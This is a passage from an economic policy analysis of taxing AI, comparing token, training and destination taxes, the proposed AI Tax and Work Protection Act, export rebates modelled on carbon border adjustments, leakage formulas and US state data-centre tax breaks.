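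H could make the tax more precise by charging a lower rate on sales by developers that check who their customers are and block dangerous requests. Under a flat rate or an origin tax, a developer owes the same whether or not it screens, so a discount would give it a reason to screen. As with other safety credits, however, a company may meet the formal conditions without doing much to stop determined criminals.

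The size of these effects is unknown. Irwin and colleagues leave open how much of a token tax developers would pass on to customers and how much customers would then cut back, and they propose studying both with computer simulations of the economy. Without estimates of both, a government cannot say how much risky use a given tax rate would prevent.

### Who pays, and on what

In most versions of the tax, the seller sends the money to the government, as a shop does with sales tax. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax digital and cloud services as consumption and have the seller collect the tax at checkout. Irwin and colleagues would also have the cloud company that runs the model check the developer's token counts and report the tax due.

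Identifying the customer is harder when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a travel website in F buys tokens from a developer and uses them to run a chatbot for holidaymakers in H. If H taxes the developer's sales, it collects nothing from this one, because the customer is a company in F. If H taxes the website's sale to the holidaymaker, it has to decide how much of the price of a hotel room is payment for AI.

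The tax can be a percentage of the price or a fixed amount per token. Irwin and colleagues prefer that developers pay a percentage of what they bill for tokens. Korinek and Lockwood describe a fee per thousand words or images. If the price of a million tokens drops from $10 to $1, a 10% tax drops from $1 to 10 cents, while a fixed fee of $1 stays the same and doubles what the customer pays. A million tokens can do as much damage at the lower price, which is an argument for the fixed fee.

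But a fixed fee is the same for a million tokens from a weak model as for a million from the most capable one. Since weak models are usually cheaper, the fee would raise their prices by a larger proportion and might push customers towards the powerful models that a tax on risk is meant to discourage. A percentage tax avoids this problem as long as more capable models cost more. A third option is a fee per token that varies by model. Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for families of models anyway, because the number of tokens in the same sentence varies by model, and also by language.

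Some critics doubt that the token is a usable unit. "How do you actually identify one token," asks Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Others would rather count arithmetic operations, but Irwin and colleagues reply that tokens at least track what the customer gets. If a developer improves its model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the operations, a tax on operations falls by half and a token tax stays the same. The reply applies to risk too, because malicious software is just as dangerous when it takes less computing to write.

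Many people pay for AI by the month, so a percentage tax on their subscriptions would have little to do with how much they use. At 10%, a $20 subscription carries $2 of tax whether the subscriber sends ten requests or ten thousand. A bigger problem is that free services would carry no tax at all. A fixed fee per token would solve both problems by charging the developer for everything its model produces. The developer might then limit or close its free service, which would hurt people who cannot afford a subscription. A government would have to decide whether the reduction in risk justified that loss.

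Irwin and colleagues would tax only companies whose revenue exceeds a threshold, to protect small firms, and they suggest phasing the tax in once AI profits reach "transformative levels". This timing suits a tax on gains but works poorly for a tax on danger, because a developer may create dangerous models for years before it makes a profit. Companies selling access to open-weight models could also easily stay under the revenue threshold. Twenty small hosting companies could each sell access to the same model without owing any tax. H could prevent this by applying the threshold to each model's total sales instead of each company's.

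### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) shows how American legislators have handled some of these choices. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill in the House on 6 August 2026, and it went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). It has not become law. The revenue would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure.

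The tax would apply to a "covered person", which includes companies that develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) or sell access to one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill tracker's summary, the company would owe either 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what customers pay for its AI services plus certain deals with related companies, whichever is larger.

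Casar explained why the bill has two calculations in a New York Times interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. Companies might change the definition of a token to escape a tax on tokens, so the bill falls back on revenue. At the starting rates, the token calculation applies only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue, which could happen if it gives many of them away. If a developer sells $3 billion of access and gives away tokens worth another $3 billion, the tax would be $90 million based on revenue and $120 million based on tokens, and the developer would pay the larger amount.

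This result depends on whether free tokens count. PRIA describes the base as tokens "processed", which could include free services and perhaps a company's own internal use. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the announcement by Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the value of tokens that companies "sell". If only sold tokens count, the token calculation would rarely exceed the revenue calculation, and neither would cover a free service.

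How the bill treats foreign companies and customers is just as important, because it determines whether the bill is a destination tax. Neither of these two summaries mentions it. The figures below apply the 3% rate on revenue to the developer from the running example, which has $3 billion of sales to American customers and $7 billion elsewhere.

| | Tax on sales to American customers | Tax on American companies' worldwide sales |
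|---|---|---|
| **American developer** | $90 million | $300 million |
| **Foreign developer** | $90 million | Nothing |

The left-hand column is a destination tax. The right-hand column resembles an origin tax, although it taxes sales rather than training. It would charge American developers for use in other countries and leave their foreign competitors untaxed in the American market. A law that taxed both American companies' worldwide sales and foreign companies' sales to Americans would cover three of the four cells in the earlier table of training and customers. Congress would therefore need to specify where the seller and the customer must be for the tax to apply.

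The rates stay at 2% and 3% while the unemployment rate is no higher than 5%, on a measure called U-4 that also counts people who have given up looking for work, and rise as it rises. Tying the rates to unemployment makes sense for a fund that creates jobs. Casar told the newspaper that a tax on AI itself grows with the problem, whereas corporate profits "could be related or unrelated" to AI. But unemployment is the wrong measure for a tax on danger, because the rate would not rise if a model became much better at helping people make weapons without putting anybody out of work.

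The rule for open-weight models has the same limitation. According to Rep. Greg Casar's office, a company that runs such a model itself owes the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. A hospital that replaced its receptionists with a downloaded model might owe the tax, but a gang that used the same model to write ransomware would not.

### The exemption for business use

H.R. 10044 would tax AI that businesses buy, because businesses are the ones that replace workers. PRIA lists exclusions only for some research and nonprofit uses. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, instead want to tax final consumers and exempt sales between businesses.

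A tax on business purchases can build up along a supply chain. Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, which uses them in an AI tutoring service that it sells to a family for $500. With a 10% tax on consumers alone, the family pays $50 of tax. If the tokens are also taxable, the software company pays $10 of tax on them and raises its price to $510. The family then pays $51 of tax, and the total tax is $61. Services that pass through more companies would carry more tax, for no good reason. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax consumer chatbots but leave out AI in manufacturing and research.

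The economist Brian Albrecht argues that this solution removes the point of an AI tax. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), he writes that with the exemption, all that remains is "a regular sales tax or VAT on AI consumer services". He prefers a broad consumption tax, which does not require officials to work out whether a person or a machine produced the good. The objection is strong for a government that wants revenue. Korinek and Lockwood could answer that they already propose to fit AI services into existing consumption taxes, and that a higher rate on services that are easy to monitor might still be worthwhile.

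A corrective tax should apply to business purchases too. If the town with the brickworks exempted bricks sold to builders, it would leave most of the smoke untaxed, because builders buy most bricks. Exempting businesses that buy AI would have the same effect. If businesses account for $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that residents of H spend on AI, the exemption cuts the revenue from a 10% tax from $300 million to $60 million. The remaining $60 million comes from consumers, who use AI for things like recipes and homework help. A company that runs thousands of agents inside its customers' computer systems pays nothing, and neither does a private laboratory that uses AI to design viruses.

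Production efficiency, the principle behind the exemption, does not require this result. Economic Forces attributes it to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who found that governments raising money should avoid taxing the things that businesses use to produce other things. Pigou's separate principle for harm to outsiders makes no exception for business buyers. Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle but doubts that it justifies a tax on computing. Companies may learn from one another's training, and later inventors may build on the results, so computing may have benefits for outsiders that would justify a subsidy. Albrecht also distrusts arguments about effects on outsiders, because people can use them to assert almost anything about AI. The disagreement is about whether business use of AI endangers other people, and by how much. If it does, neither principle justifies exempting it.

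H could tax business use without letting the tax build up if it taxed tokens once, when the model produces them, and did not tax the services that other companies build with them. Excise taxes on fuel work like this. A haulage company pays the tax on its diesel, and nobody charges fuel tax again on the furniture it delivers. In the tutoring example, the family would pay $510 instead of $561, and the price would still include $10 for the risk of the tokens.

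### Training and in-house models

Faivre and Cen object that a tax on tokens or paid access misses the training and development behind the models, and that it encourages firms to switch to computing that does not involve buying tokens. The first objection, which is also the argument for an origin tax, carries weight because Epoch AI estimates that half or more of the leading developers' computing is not used to serve customers.

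A tax on sales also discourages training, since customers eventually pay for it, but only for models that the developer expects to sell in H. H cannot easily fix this gap by counting the tokens that a model processes during training. Faivre and Cen report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If the law valued them at $1 per million, a 2% tax on the resulting $15 million would raise $300,000. This undervalues training because a token's market price reflects the cost of producing an answer, and training uses far more computing per token.

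The second part of the objection concerns customers who stop buying. Faivre and Cen think that a low enough rate would keep most of them, since developing AI in-house is expensive for a company that merely uses it as a tool. Their argument works well for small customers. At 10%, a firm that spends $200,000 a year on tokens would save $20,000 by leaving, which would not pay for one engineer. A bank that spends $200 million would save $20 million, and it could download and adapt an open-weight model instead of developing its own. Irwin and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. They suggest that governments keep an international register of advanced chips, so that they at least know who can run powerful models.

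A rule that treats internal use as a sale could cover some of this. If the bank runs a model for its own staff in H, the law could value the tokens at market prices and tax them as though the bank had bought them. It could do the same when an AI developer in H uses its own model for research. The law would have to define whose use counts, and the tax office would depend on companies to report use that produces no invoice.

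Faivre and Cen also consider taxing purchases of data-centre computing instead of tokens. This would cover training as well as inference. But a foreign developer buys its computing in F, perhaps from another foreign company, and H has no part in that purchase. H would therefore gain a tax on training at home but lose the destination tax on foreign models that its residents use.

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to face a larger version of the same problem. They imagine a later stage in which AI systems run companies on their own and reinvest most of what they earn in data centres and power plants. People would then buy only a small part of what the economy produces, and a tax on their purchases would miss the rest. In that case, they would consider taxing the resources that AI systems accumulate. They present this scenario as hypothetical, but AI companies already do something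 similar on a smaller scale when they use their own models to build the next ones.

The remaining reply is to keep the tax on use and add a second tax upstream. Faivre and Cen mention an excise tax on data centres. Irwin and colleagues, who rank token taxes above taxes on computing, would also welcome combining the two. A developer in H would then owe both taxes on a model it trains and sells at home, and H would have to decide what to charge when the customer is abroad.

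## Export rebates and the case for combining both taxes

Governments already refund VAT on exports, so tax offices could easily apply the same rule to an AI tax. But a tax on danger has a different purpose from a tax on consumption. When the danger comes from building a model, refunding exporters can cancel most of the tax.

### Why consumption taxes refund exports

Suppose a firm in H sells a $100 machine to a buyer in F, and both countries have a 20% VAT. If H kept its tax, the buyer would pay H's $20 and F's tax on top, while a rival machine made in F would carry only F's tax. The buyer might choose the rival even if it were worse. The export rebate removes H's tax, so the two machines compete on price and quality. Cole calls this principle production location neutrality in *Tariffs by Another Name*, a Tax Foundation paper on cross-border services.

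A VAT also makes the refund easy to calculate, because each business gets a credit for the tax on its purchases and the invoices record the amount. Cole objects that cruder taxes on gross revenue offer no such credits, and a single charge on tokens would have a mild version of this problem. If a software company in H pays $10 of token tax while writing a program that it sells in F, H can refund the $10 only by checking how the company used AI.

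The Joint Economic Committee's *Border Tax Adjustment Would Curtail Profit Shifting and Provide Other Benefits* (2026), a US congressional brief, gives another reason for export rebates. If Americans pay a charge on everything they import, they buy less from abroad, so foreigners earn fewer dollars and can afford fewer American exports. An equal subsidy for exports cancels this effect. The committee expects the dollar to rise by about 27% if the United States adjusts its whole business tax in this way, which would leave trade roughly unchanged. A tax on AI alone is too narrow to move the exchange rate much, so this reason hardly applies to it.

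None of these reasons concerns harm to other people. Suppose the brickworks sells 70% of its bricks outside the town. The smoke from making those bricks drifts over the same houses as the smoke from making the rest. If the town refunded the smoke charge on every brick sold outside it, the owner would pay for just 30% of the damage and would install a filter only if it were very cheap.

### What the refund leaves unpriced

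The developer in the running example spends $3 billion on training and makes 30% of its sales in H. To adjust a training tax at the border, H has to divide that spending between the two markets, and the obvious method is to divide it in proportion to sales. This assigns $900 million to H's customers and $2.1 billion to F's.

If the developer trains in H, it first owes 10% of $3 billion, or $300 million. A full export rebate returns 10% of $2.1 billion, or $210 million, and leaves $90 million. If it trains in F, H's import charge is 10% of $900 million, which is also $90 million. (The 10% destination tax in the earlier example raised $300 million because it applied to sales. This one applies to the training behind those sales.)

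| | Trained in H | Trained in F | Saved by moving to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin tax alone** | $300 million | Nothing | $300 million |
| **Full border adjustment** | $90 million | $90 million | Nothing |
| **Combined tax, no rebate** | $300 million | $90 million | $210 million |
| **Combined tax, half rebate** | $195 million | $90 million | $105 million |

The main advantage of full border adjustment is that it gives the developer no tax reason to leave. But if 10% is the right tax rate for the danger of training, the developer pays only $90 million for the $300 million of expected harm it imposes on other people. The rebate also weakens the incentive to train less, because another $1 billion of training would cost the developer $30 million in tax instead of $100 million. A developer in H with no customers there would pay nothing, although an accident in its laboratory would endanger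 its neighbours first.

The combined tax keeps the full charge on training in H and adds the import charge. It charges for the full danger of domestic training, but gives the developer a $210 million incentive to move that training abroad.

### If foreign customers switch

The argument for a rebate, despite all this, is that without one the danger may move abroad. If H's tax makes its developers' models worse or more expensive, customers in F can buy from developers who pay no tax, and those developers will train more. Weisbach and Kortum (2023), in *Climate Change Policy in the International Context*, make the same point about carbon. Factories that relocate to escape a carbon price keep polluting from a less suitable place, and the country that imposed the price loses them. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to seek the lowest taxes too, and to move computation abroad if taxes are lower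 there.

Leakage is the rise in the taxed activity abroad as a share of its fall at home. Suppose the tax leads H's developers to cut $1 billion of training and F's developers to add $400 million. Leakage is 40%, and the world has $600 million less training. At 100%, the tax would move training abroad without making anyone safer. If training in F is twice as dangerous per dollar, because developers there test less, even 60% leakage would leave the world in slightly more danger than before.

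How readily customers switch depends partly on price. A carbon tax raises a steelmaker's cost for each tonne of steel it sells, but a training tax does not grow with use, so it gives a developer little reason to raise prices. Even if the developer passed on the full $210 million to customers in F, their prices would rise by only 3%. At the rate of about 33% from the more alarming guess about catastrophe, passing on the full tax would raise prices by 10%, enough to send some customers elsewhere. The tax will probably drive away more customers by reducing quality, since a developer that trains less will eventually have a worse model to sell.

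When customers switch from H's developer to one in F, the danger from training does not necessarily move with them. If the developer in F has already trained a rival model, it can serve a million of these customers without any more training. The danger from training rises in F only if the developer spends its new income on bigger training runs. To know whether a rebate is worthwhile, H would have to estimate how foreign developers would change their training budgets, which a survey of customers would not reveal.

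Harm from use, by contrast, follows the customer. If a criminal in F switches from a model trained in H to one trained in F, all the danger of malicious software immediately moves with them. H gains only if the second developer refuses a criminal whom the first would have served. So when customers can switch easily, keeping a tax on foreign use does little to protect H's hospitals. When no foreign model is nearly as good, the tax can reduce use, including some dangerous use that might reach H.

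The refund is easiest to defend for harm that stays in the customer's country. If companies in F use a model to screen job applicants unfairly, F's government can tax or ban the practice, and a tax in H would not make H's residents safer. A government that worries mainly about such harm should therefore refund the tax on exports, as with a VAT. If its main worry is laboratory accidents, it should be reluctant to refund anything unless it has good evidence that training will otherwise move abroad.

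### Dividing one training run among markets

Both the rebate and the import charge require H to divide the cost of training between countries. For steel, the division has a physical basis, because each extra tonne that a mill exports requires more coal, and an inspector can estimate the emissions from that tonne. But an extra customer for a model requires no extra training. If every customer in F cancelled, the $3 billion of training would still have happened, along with any danger it caused.

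Any rule for dividing it is therefore a convention. Suppose customers in H account for 30% of purchases by value, 15% of tokens used (because they pay more per token), and 40% of subscriptions.

| Rule for dividing training | H's share | Tax after full border adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | 30% | $90 million |
| **Tokens** | 15% | $45 million |
| **Subscriptions** | 40% | $120 million |

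Nothing about the danger determines which of these figures is right. One advantage of using sales is that auditors already check them. Sales also roughly track the income that persuaded the developer to train the model. But a developer could shift the split by charging less in H and more in F, or by selling to a multinational customer through its office in F. The split would also change with the market. If sales in H fell to $1 billion, H's share would drop to an eighth and the tax to $37.5 million, even though the model and the danger stayed the same.

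The convention can produce a rebate that has little to do with the harm. A company that trains a model only for its own research would owe H the full $300 million. If it then sold a single $1,000 subscription to a customer in F and nothing in H, all its sales would be exports, so it would get the entire $300 million back. H could prevent this by counting the company's own use as a domestic sale, but the tax would then depend on the price officials assigned to work that nobody bought.

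Timing is a smaller difficulty. The developer sells the model for months or years after training it, so when the tax falls due, nobody knows what share of sales will be foreign. H could collect the full amount at the start and pay refunds as foreign sales come in.

A combined tax without a rebate avoids the division for models trained in H, since the developer pays on all of its training. H still needs a rule for taxing imported models. It could also charge foreign developers for the whole training run, so that moving to F would save nothing. But a foreign developer with $200 million of sales in H would owe $300 million and would withdraw from the market. If ten countries did the same, a developer selling in all of them would pay ten times for the same danger. Cole argues that a country's tax claim should be proportional to its real connection with the taxpayer, and a charge based on local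 sales is at least consistent with that limit.

### Kortum and Weisbach's carbon model

Economists have studied the same problem with carbon for decades. *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy* (Kortum and Weisbach, 2025) works out what a group of countries should do when the rest of the world does nothing. Its model has two regions, Home and Foreign, that both extract fossil fuel and sell it at one world price. Firms burn the fuel to make goods, and each region exports the goods it makes relatively cheaply. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Home chooses its policy knowing that Foreign will only react to prices, and that policy may not leave Foreign worse off.

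Home cannot solve the problem with one tax. If it taxes its own drillers, the world price of fuel rises and Foreign's drillers produce more. If it taxes its own factories and motorists for burning fuel, demand falls, the world price drops, and Foreign burns more. Home can balance the two effects on the world price by using some of each tax.

The best policy taxes extraction at the full harm that a tonne does to the whole world, and Home then applies a border adjustment to fuel at a lower rate. Suppose the harm is $200 a tonne and the border rate is $100. A driller in Home owes $200 on each tonne and gets $100 back if it exports the fuel, while an importer pays $100. The driller therefore bears $100 of the tax and fuel users in Home bear the other $100. Kortum and Weisbach find a nearly even split like this when they simulate the policy for the OECD countries.

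Importers pay the same $100 for each tonne of carbon emitted in making their goods. Exporters get no rebate, because a factory that recovered its carbon charge on everything it sold abroad would have no reason to make those products cleanly. Home instead pays exporters a per-item subsidy, only on goods that Foreign would otherwise make for itself. Exporters still pay for every tonne of carbon, so they keep their clean methods, and their products replace ones that Foreign would have made with more carbon.

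In the simulation, the OECD countries account for about a third of the world's emissions. When the harm from emissions is $400 a tonne, their policy cuts global emissions by a fifth and is worth nearly $1.5 trillion to them. Some of the cut happens in countries with no carbon tax.

Kortum and Weisbach also solve the problem for governments that cannot subsidize exports. If Home taxes the carbon in everything its residents consume, including imports, the best tax on exports is

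*export rate = (1 − L) × home rate*

where *L* is the share of the reduction in exported carbon that Foreign's own production replaces. With no leakage, Home should keep the whole charge on exports. With 100% leakage it should refund everything, and in between the refund rises in a straight line. The formula turns the quarrel about rebates into a question about one number, which for carbon taxes across a whole economy typically falls between 5% and 25%.

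In the running example, leakage of 40% would mean that H keeps 60% of the $210 million tax on exports, or $126 million, and refunds $84 million. The developer would owe $216 million if it trained in H and $90 million if it trained in F.

### From fuel to AI

Home's reasons for taxing drilling at the full worldwide harm do not fully apply to training in H, because a developer can train its next model in another country, while an oil field cannot move. Training is more like factory production, which Kortum and Weisbach tax at less than the full harm. The nearest thing to fuel in AI is probably the advanced chip, which every large developer needs and which sells on a world market. If a tax on training in H reduces demand for chips there, chips may become cheaper or easier to get in F, and F's developers may train more. This leakage could occur even if no customer switched and no company moved.

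The formula also needs some care when applied to AI. In the carbon model, a factory makes goods for each market separately, so a government can set one rate on the carbon in exports and another on the carbon in domestic sales. A developer trains one model for all markets, so H can apply the export rate only to a share of the training that it sets by convention. Also, a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while $1 billion of training can produce a nearly harmless model or a very dangerous one.

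The argument against a full refund still applies, because it requires only that the harm is global and leakage is below 100%. So does the idea of helping exporters without refunding the tax on the dangerous activity itself. H could do this by paying developers a fixed 3 cents per dollar of foreign sales. In the running example, this comes to $210 million, the same as a full rebate, so the developer would again owe $90 million.

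If the developer adds $1 billion of training and its sales don't change, the ordinary rebate returns $70 million of the extra $100 million of tax. The fixed payment stays at $210 million, so the developer bears the whole $100 million. With the fixed payment, H would relieve its exporters while still charging the full tax on additional training.

Under the fixed payment, a company that sold a great deal abroad and trained very little could receive more than it owed, so H would need a cap, and a company at the cap would again pay nothing for a little more training. The payment would also reward every foreign sale, including sales to customers nobody had checked. Kortum and Weisbach's policy subsidizes only low-carbon exports. The AI equivalent would pay only for models that had passed serious safety tests, and its effectiveness would depend on the quality of those tests.

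### How the EU treats exports

The EU has had something close to a combined tax since January 2026. Its factories must hold permits for the carbon they emit. Under the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), companies that import steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity or hydrogen must buy certificates to cover the difference between the carbon cost abroad and in the EU, as the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* explains. European companies that export these goods get no refund. The system therefore charges for carbon emitted in European production and for carbon in imports of these goods.

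Free permits have given exporters some protection. The EU gives them to industries that might move production abroad, but it is now withdrawing them from the sectors that the import charge covers. According to EUROMETAL's *EU's carbon border levy struggles to adjust to exports*, the European Commission estimated in 2021 that exporters would lose 6.8% of their market share if the import charge came in without any help for them. In 2018, exports made up 22% of European iron and steel production by value. A steel industry lobbyist warned of leakage, with "production and emissions moving outside Europe rather than being reduced globally".

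The EU has postponed a decision on help for exporters several times. The European Parliament's *CBAM* describes a June 2025 deal that simplified the import charge and left the Commission to assess help for exporters in early 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a temporary fund that would refund some permit costs from 2026 and 2027. A commissioner called it "very much linked to the conversation about exports" in the European Commission's *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Séjourné and Commissioners Hoekstra at the press conference*. EUROMETAL puts the fund at about €300 million a year and reports that member states had stalled it by mid-2026, partly because it would take a quarter of their income from the import charge. The word "export" does not appear in the proposal because World Trade Organization rules restrict export subsidies on goods. The rules on services, which would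 probably cover access to AI, are looser.

The Indian magazine Down To Earth argues that developing countries are in effect subsidizing European industry if the EU uses income from the import charge to compensate its exporters. H would face the same complaint if it used a charge on foreign developers to pay its AI exporters.

In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to slow the withdrawal of free permits instead. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) gives 2038 rather than 2034 as the proposed end date for the sectors under the import charge, and lists no separate refund for exports. EUROMETAL's *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk* gives the yearly figures.

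| Year | Free permits under existing law | Free permits under the July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **2026** | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| **2028** | 90% | 91.5% |
| **2030** | 51.5% | 59% |
| **2032** | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| **2034** | 0% | 15% |
| **2038** | 0% | 0% |

The extra permits would go to factories whether they export or not, and from 2031 companies would have to invest in cutting emissions to receive them. This would help exporters only as part of a larger group, and would use more free permits than helping exporters alone. *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief explainer (Dwyer, 2026), quotes one campaigner who says that the extension "rewards delay instead of industrial decarbonisation". Member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on the proposal.

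EU lawmakers have moved faster on imports. On 1 December 2026 the Council and the Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 products further along the supply chain from 2028, with an emergency brake for price spikes (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). The deal still needs formal adoption. EUROMETAL notes that European manufacturers that turn steel into such products and sell them abroad pay more for materials because of the import charge but receive no free permits. A software company that exports programs written with taxed tokens would be in the same position.

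A proposal from ERCST, a think tank, may be the most useful European idea for an AI tax, though nobody has adopted it. It would give exporters certificates based on a standard emission level for each product, regardless of what the factory emitted. A factory cleaner than the standard would keep the benefit. Like the fixed payment on foreign AI sales, this would compensate companies for exporting but not for polluting.

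Kortum and Weisbach point out that, unlike their best policy, the EU's policy puts no part of the carbon price on extraction and has no subsidy to expand clean exports, so exports probably shrink. The political record also suggests that once a government has refused exporters a refund, they will press for another form of help every year, which may be less well aimed than the refund.

### The US Constitution's ban on export taxes

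If H is the United States, it may not be free to choose. The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court reads it strictly. In 1996 the Court ruled for IBM against a federal tax on insurance for goods in export transit. Two years later it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value, which made it a tax rather than a fee for using the port.

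The ban does not protect everything that leaves the country. In 1904 the Court upheld a tax on filled cheese, in which other fats replace the cream, even though the maker had produced the cheese for a foreign buyer. The tax was on manufacture and applied wherever the cheese was going.

A training tax looks much like the cheese tax. The developer owes it for work done in the United States, usually before the model has customers, and the rate doesn't depend on who those customers are. Congress could therefore probably refuse to rebate the tax on exports without violating the Export Clause.

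A tax on sales to foreign customers is legally riskier. "Articles" ordinarily means goods, and the services in the Court's export cases, such as insurance, were closely tied to shipping goods. The Court does not seem to have decided whether a service delivered over the internet can be an article. A downloadable model might qualify more easily than answers sent from a data centre in Virginia. If AI access did qualify, Congress could not tax foreign sales at all. The version of H.R. 10044 that covers American companies' worldwide sales would then lose $210 million of the $300 million it would collect from the developer in the example. This gives the United States a legal reason, in addition to the economic ones, to place any tax on models that serve foreigners on their training.

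### The combined tax

The case for a combined tax starts from the risk that a training accident in one country could hurt people anywhere. The home country, H, therefore taxes training on its territory. It keeps most or all of that tax when models are sold abroad, refunding exporters only as far as evidence of leakage justifies. It also taxes imports so that its residents cannot avoid the tax by buying from the foreign country, F. The only models that escape H's tax are those both trained and sold in F.

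The tax works best for a large market. In the running example, H buys 30% of the model, and moving to F saves the developer $210 million. If H bought only 5%, moving would save $285 million after an import charge of $15 million, almost as much as it would save under an origin tax alone. If H were a group of countries that bought 80%, moving would save $60 million. A small country that hosts a large developer therefore gains little from the import charge and has more reason to offer a rebate or find partners.

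Cole objects that countries will choose whichever principle suits them. He describes the likely result as "source-based taxation for my exporters, but destination-based taxation for my importers", and a combined tax without a rebate fits that description exactly. He is concerned with income taxes, and he would probably see the combined tax as a tariff with a better justification. The justification is good if training in H endangers other people, since a refund would then leave part of that danger untaxed. But a government that wanted to protect its industry could make the same argument, and its critics would find it hard to tell which motive it had.

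The objection is stronger if F responds with its own combined tax. A developer in H would then owe $300 million to H and $210 million to F for the same training, a total of $510 million for $300 million of expected harm. A developer in F would owe $390 million. The usual remedy is a credit for tax paid elsewhere. The EU's import charge already allows a deduction for carbon prices that foreign producers have paid. With full credits, each developer would owe $300 million in total, all to the country where it trained, and would save nothing by moving between the two.

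Export rebates would do no harm in that situation either. If both countries taxed at 10% and fully adjusted at the border, H would collect $90 million and F would collect $210 million, so the developer would again pay for the whole danger. A rebate leaves harm untaxed only while the customer's country charges nothing. An import charge with a credit gives F a reason to adopt a tax, because until it does, its developers pay H $90 million for each such model. If F taxed at the same rate, it would keep that money.

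## How far training and use would move to escape each tax

A developer that trains in H pays $210 million more than one that trains in F under the combined tax, and $300 million more under an origin tax. If most developers left H to avoid the tax, H would lose the revenue and the chance to inspect their laboratories, and training would be about as dangerous as before. A destination tax gives developers no reason to move their training, but it gives companies that use AI a reason to use it elsewhere.

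### Leakage as a formula

As a formula, leakage (*L*) is:

*L* = rise in the taxed activity abroad ÷ fall in the taxed activity at home

Suppose ten developers in H each spend $3 billion a year on training. H introduces a 10% origin tax, and each developer cuts its training by 5%, or $150 million, so training in H falls by $1.5 billion. Rivals in F win some of these developers' customers and add $300 million of training. Leakage is therefore 20%, and training worldwide falls by $1.2 billion.

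If one of the ten developers instead moves its whole budget to F, training in H falls by $4.35 billion, because $3 billion leaves and the other nine trim $1.35 billion. Training in F rises by $3.3 billion, which brings leakage to 76%, but worldwide training still falls by $1.05 billion, nearly as much as before.

A high leakage rate therefore does not prove that a tax has failed, unless training in F is also more dangerous. The tax increases the total danger if

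*L* × (danger per dollar in F ÷ danger per dollar in H) > 1

If training in F is twice as dangerous, the result is 0.4 in the first case, so the tax still helps. In the second case it is about 1.5, so a single departure makes the world less safe.

### When a developer would leave

A developer trains abroad if the tax it saves is greater than the extra cost of training there. The table applies this rule to three developers that each spend $3 billion on training and make 30% of their sales in H, but face different costs abroad.

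| Extra yearly cost of training in F | Origin tax (saves $300 million) | Combined tax (saves $210 million) | Destination tax (saves nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$100 million** | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| **$250 million** | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| **$400 million** | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The import charge in the combined tax keeps the second developer at home but not the first, which could train in F almost as cheaply as in H.

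The rate matters at least as much as the type of tax. At the 0.3% rate, which comes from the milder guess about catastrophe, the origin tax is about $10 million, and hardly any developer would move to avoid it. At 33% it is about $1 billion, and all three developers in the table would leave. The people who think training is most dangerous therefore want the rate most likely to drive it away.

Subsidies in F add to the saving from moving. Bruckner, Edenhofer and colleagues use the term "green leakage" for industries that move to collect subsidies for clean production rather than to escape a carbon price. If F offered the second developer $50 million a year to move there, its gain from leaving the combined tax would rise to $260 million and it would move.

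Part of the cost of moving is a one-time payment, so the decision also depends on how far ahead the developer looks. Suppose this payment is $1 billion. Spread over 15 years at 10% interest, it is about $131 million a year, and the developer would leave under either tax. Over five years, it is about $264 million a year, and only the origin tax would drive the developer out. Data centre companies usually consider the cost of a site over 15 to 20 years, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. However, a developer counts 15 years of savings only if it expects the tax to last that long. Virginia's electricity tax expires in July 2028, which is probably too soon for the tax savings to cover a new site elsewhere.

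Developers are also likely to respond slowly, because a company that has already built a data centre in H, or rented one for several years, has to pay for it even if it leaves. New projects can go anywhere. A survey taken a year after the tax began could therefore find little leakage even if most of it was still to come.

### Tax breaks for data centres in US states

Nobody has tried an origin tax on AI, so the best evidence on how data centres respond to tax comes from competition among American states. Forty of them subsidize data centres, most often by waiving sales tax on equipment, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by CBPP, a think tank that opposes the subsidies. Texas and Virginia each give up more than $1 billion a year in tax revenue.

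Several states have asked how much building they would have lost without the tax break. The answers vary widely.

| State | Share of data centre activity due to the tax break |
|---|---|
| **Virginia, 2019 study** | 90% |
| **Minnesota, 2013** | 50% |
| **Georgia, 2025 study** | 30% |
| **Minnesota, 2024** | 24% |

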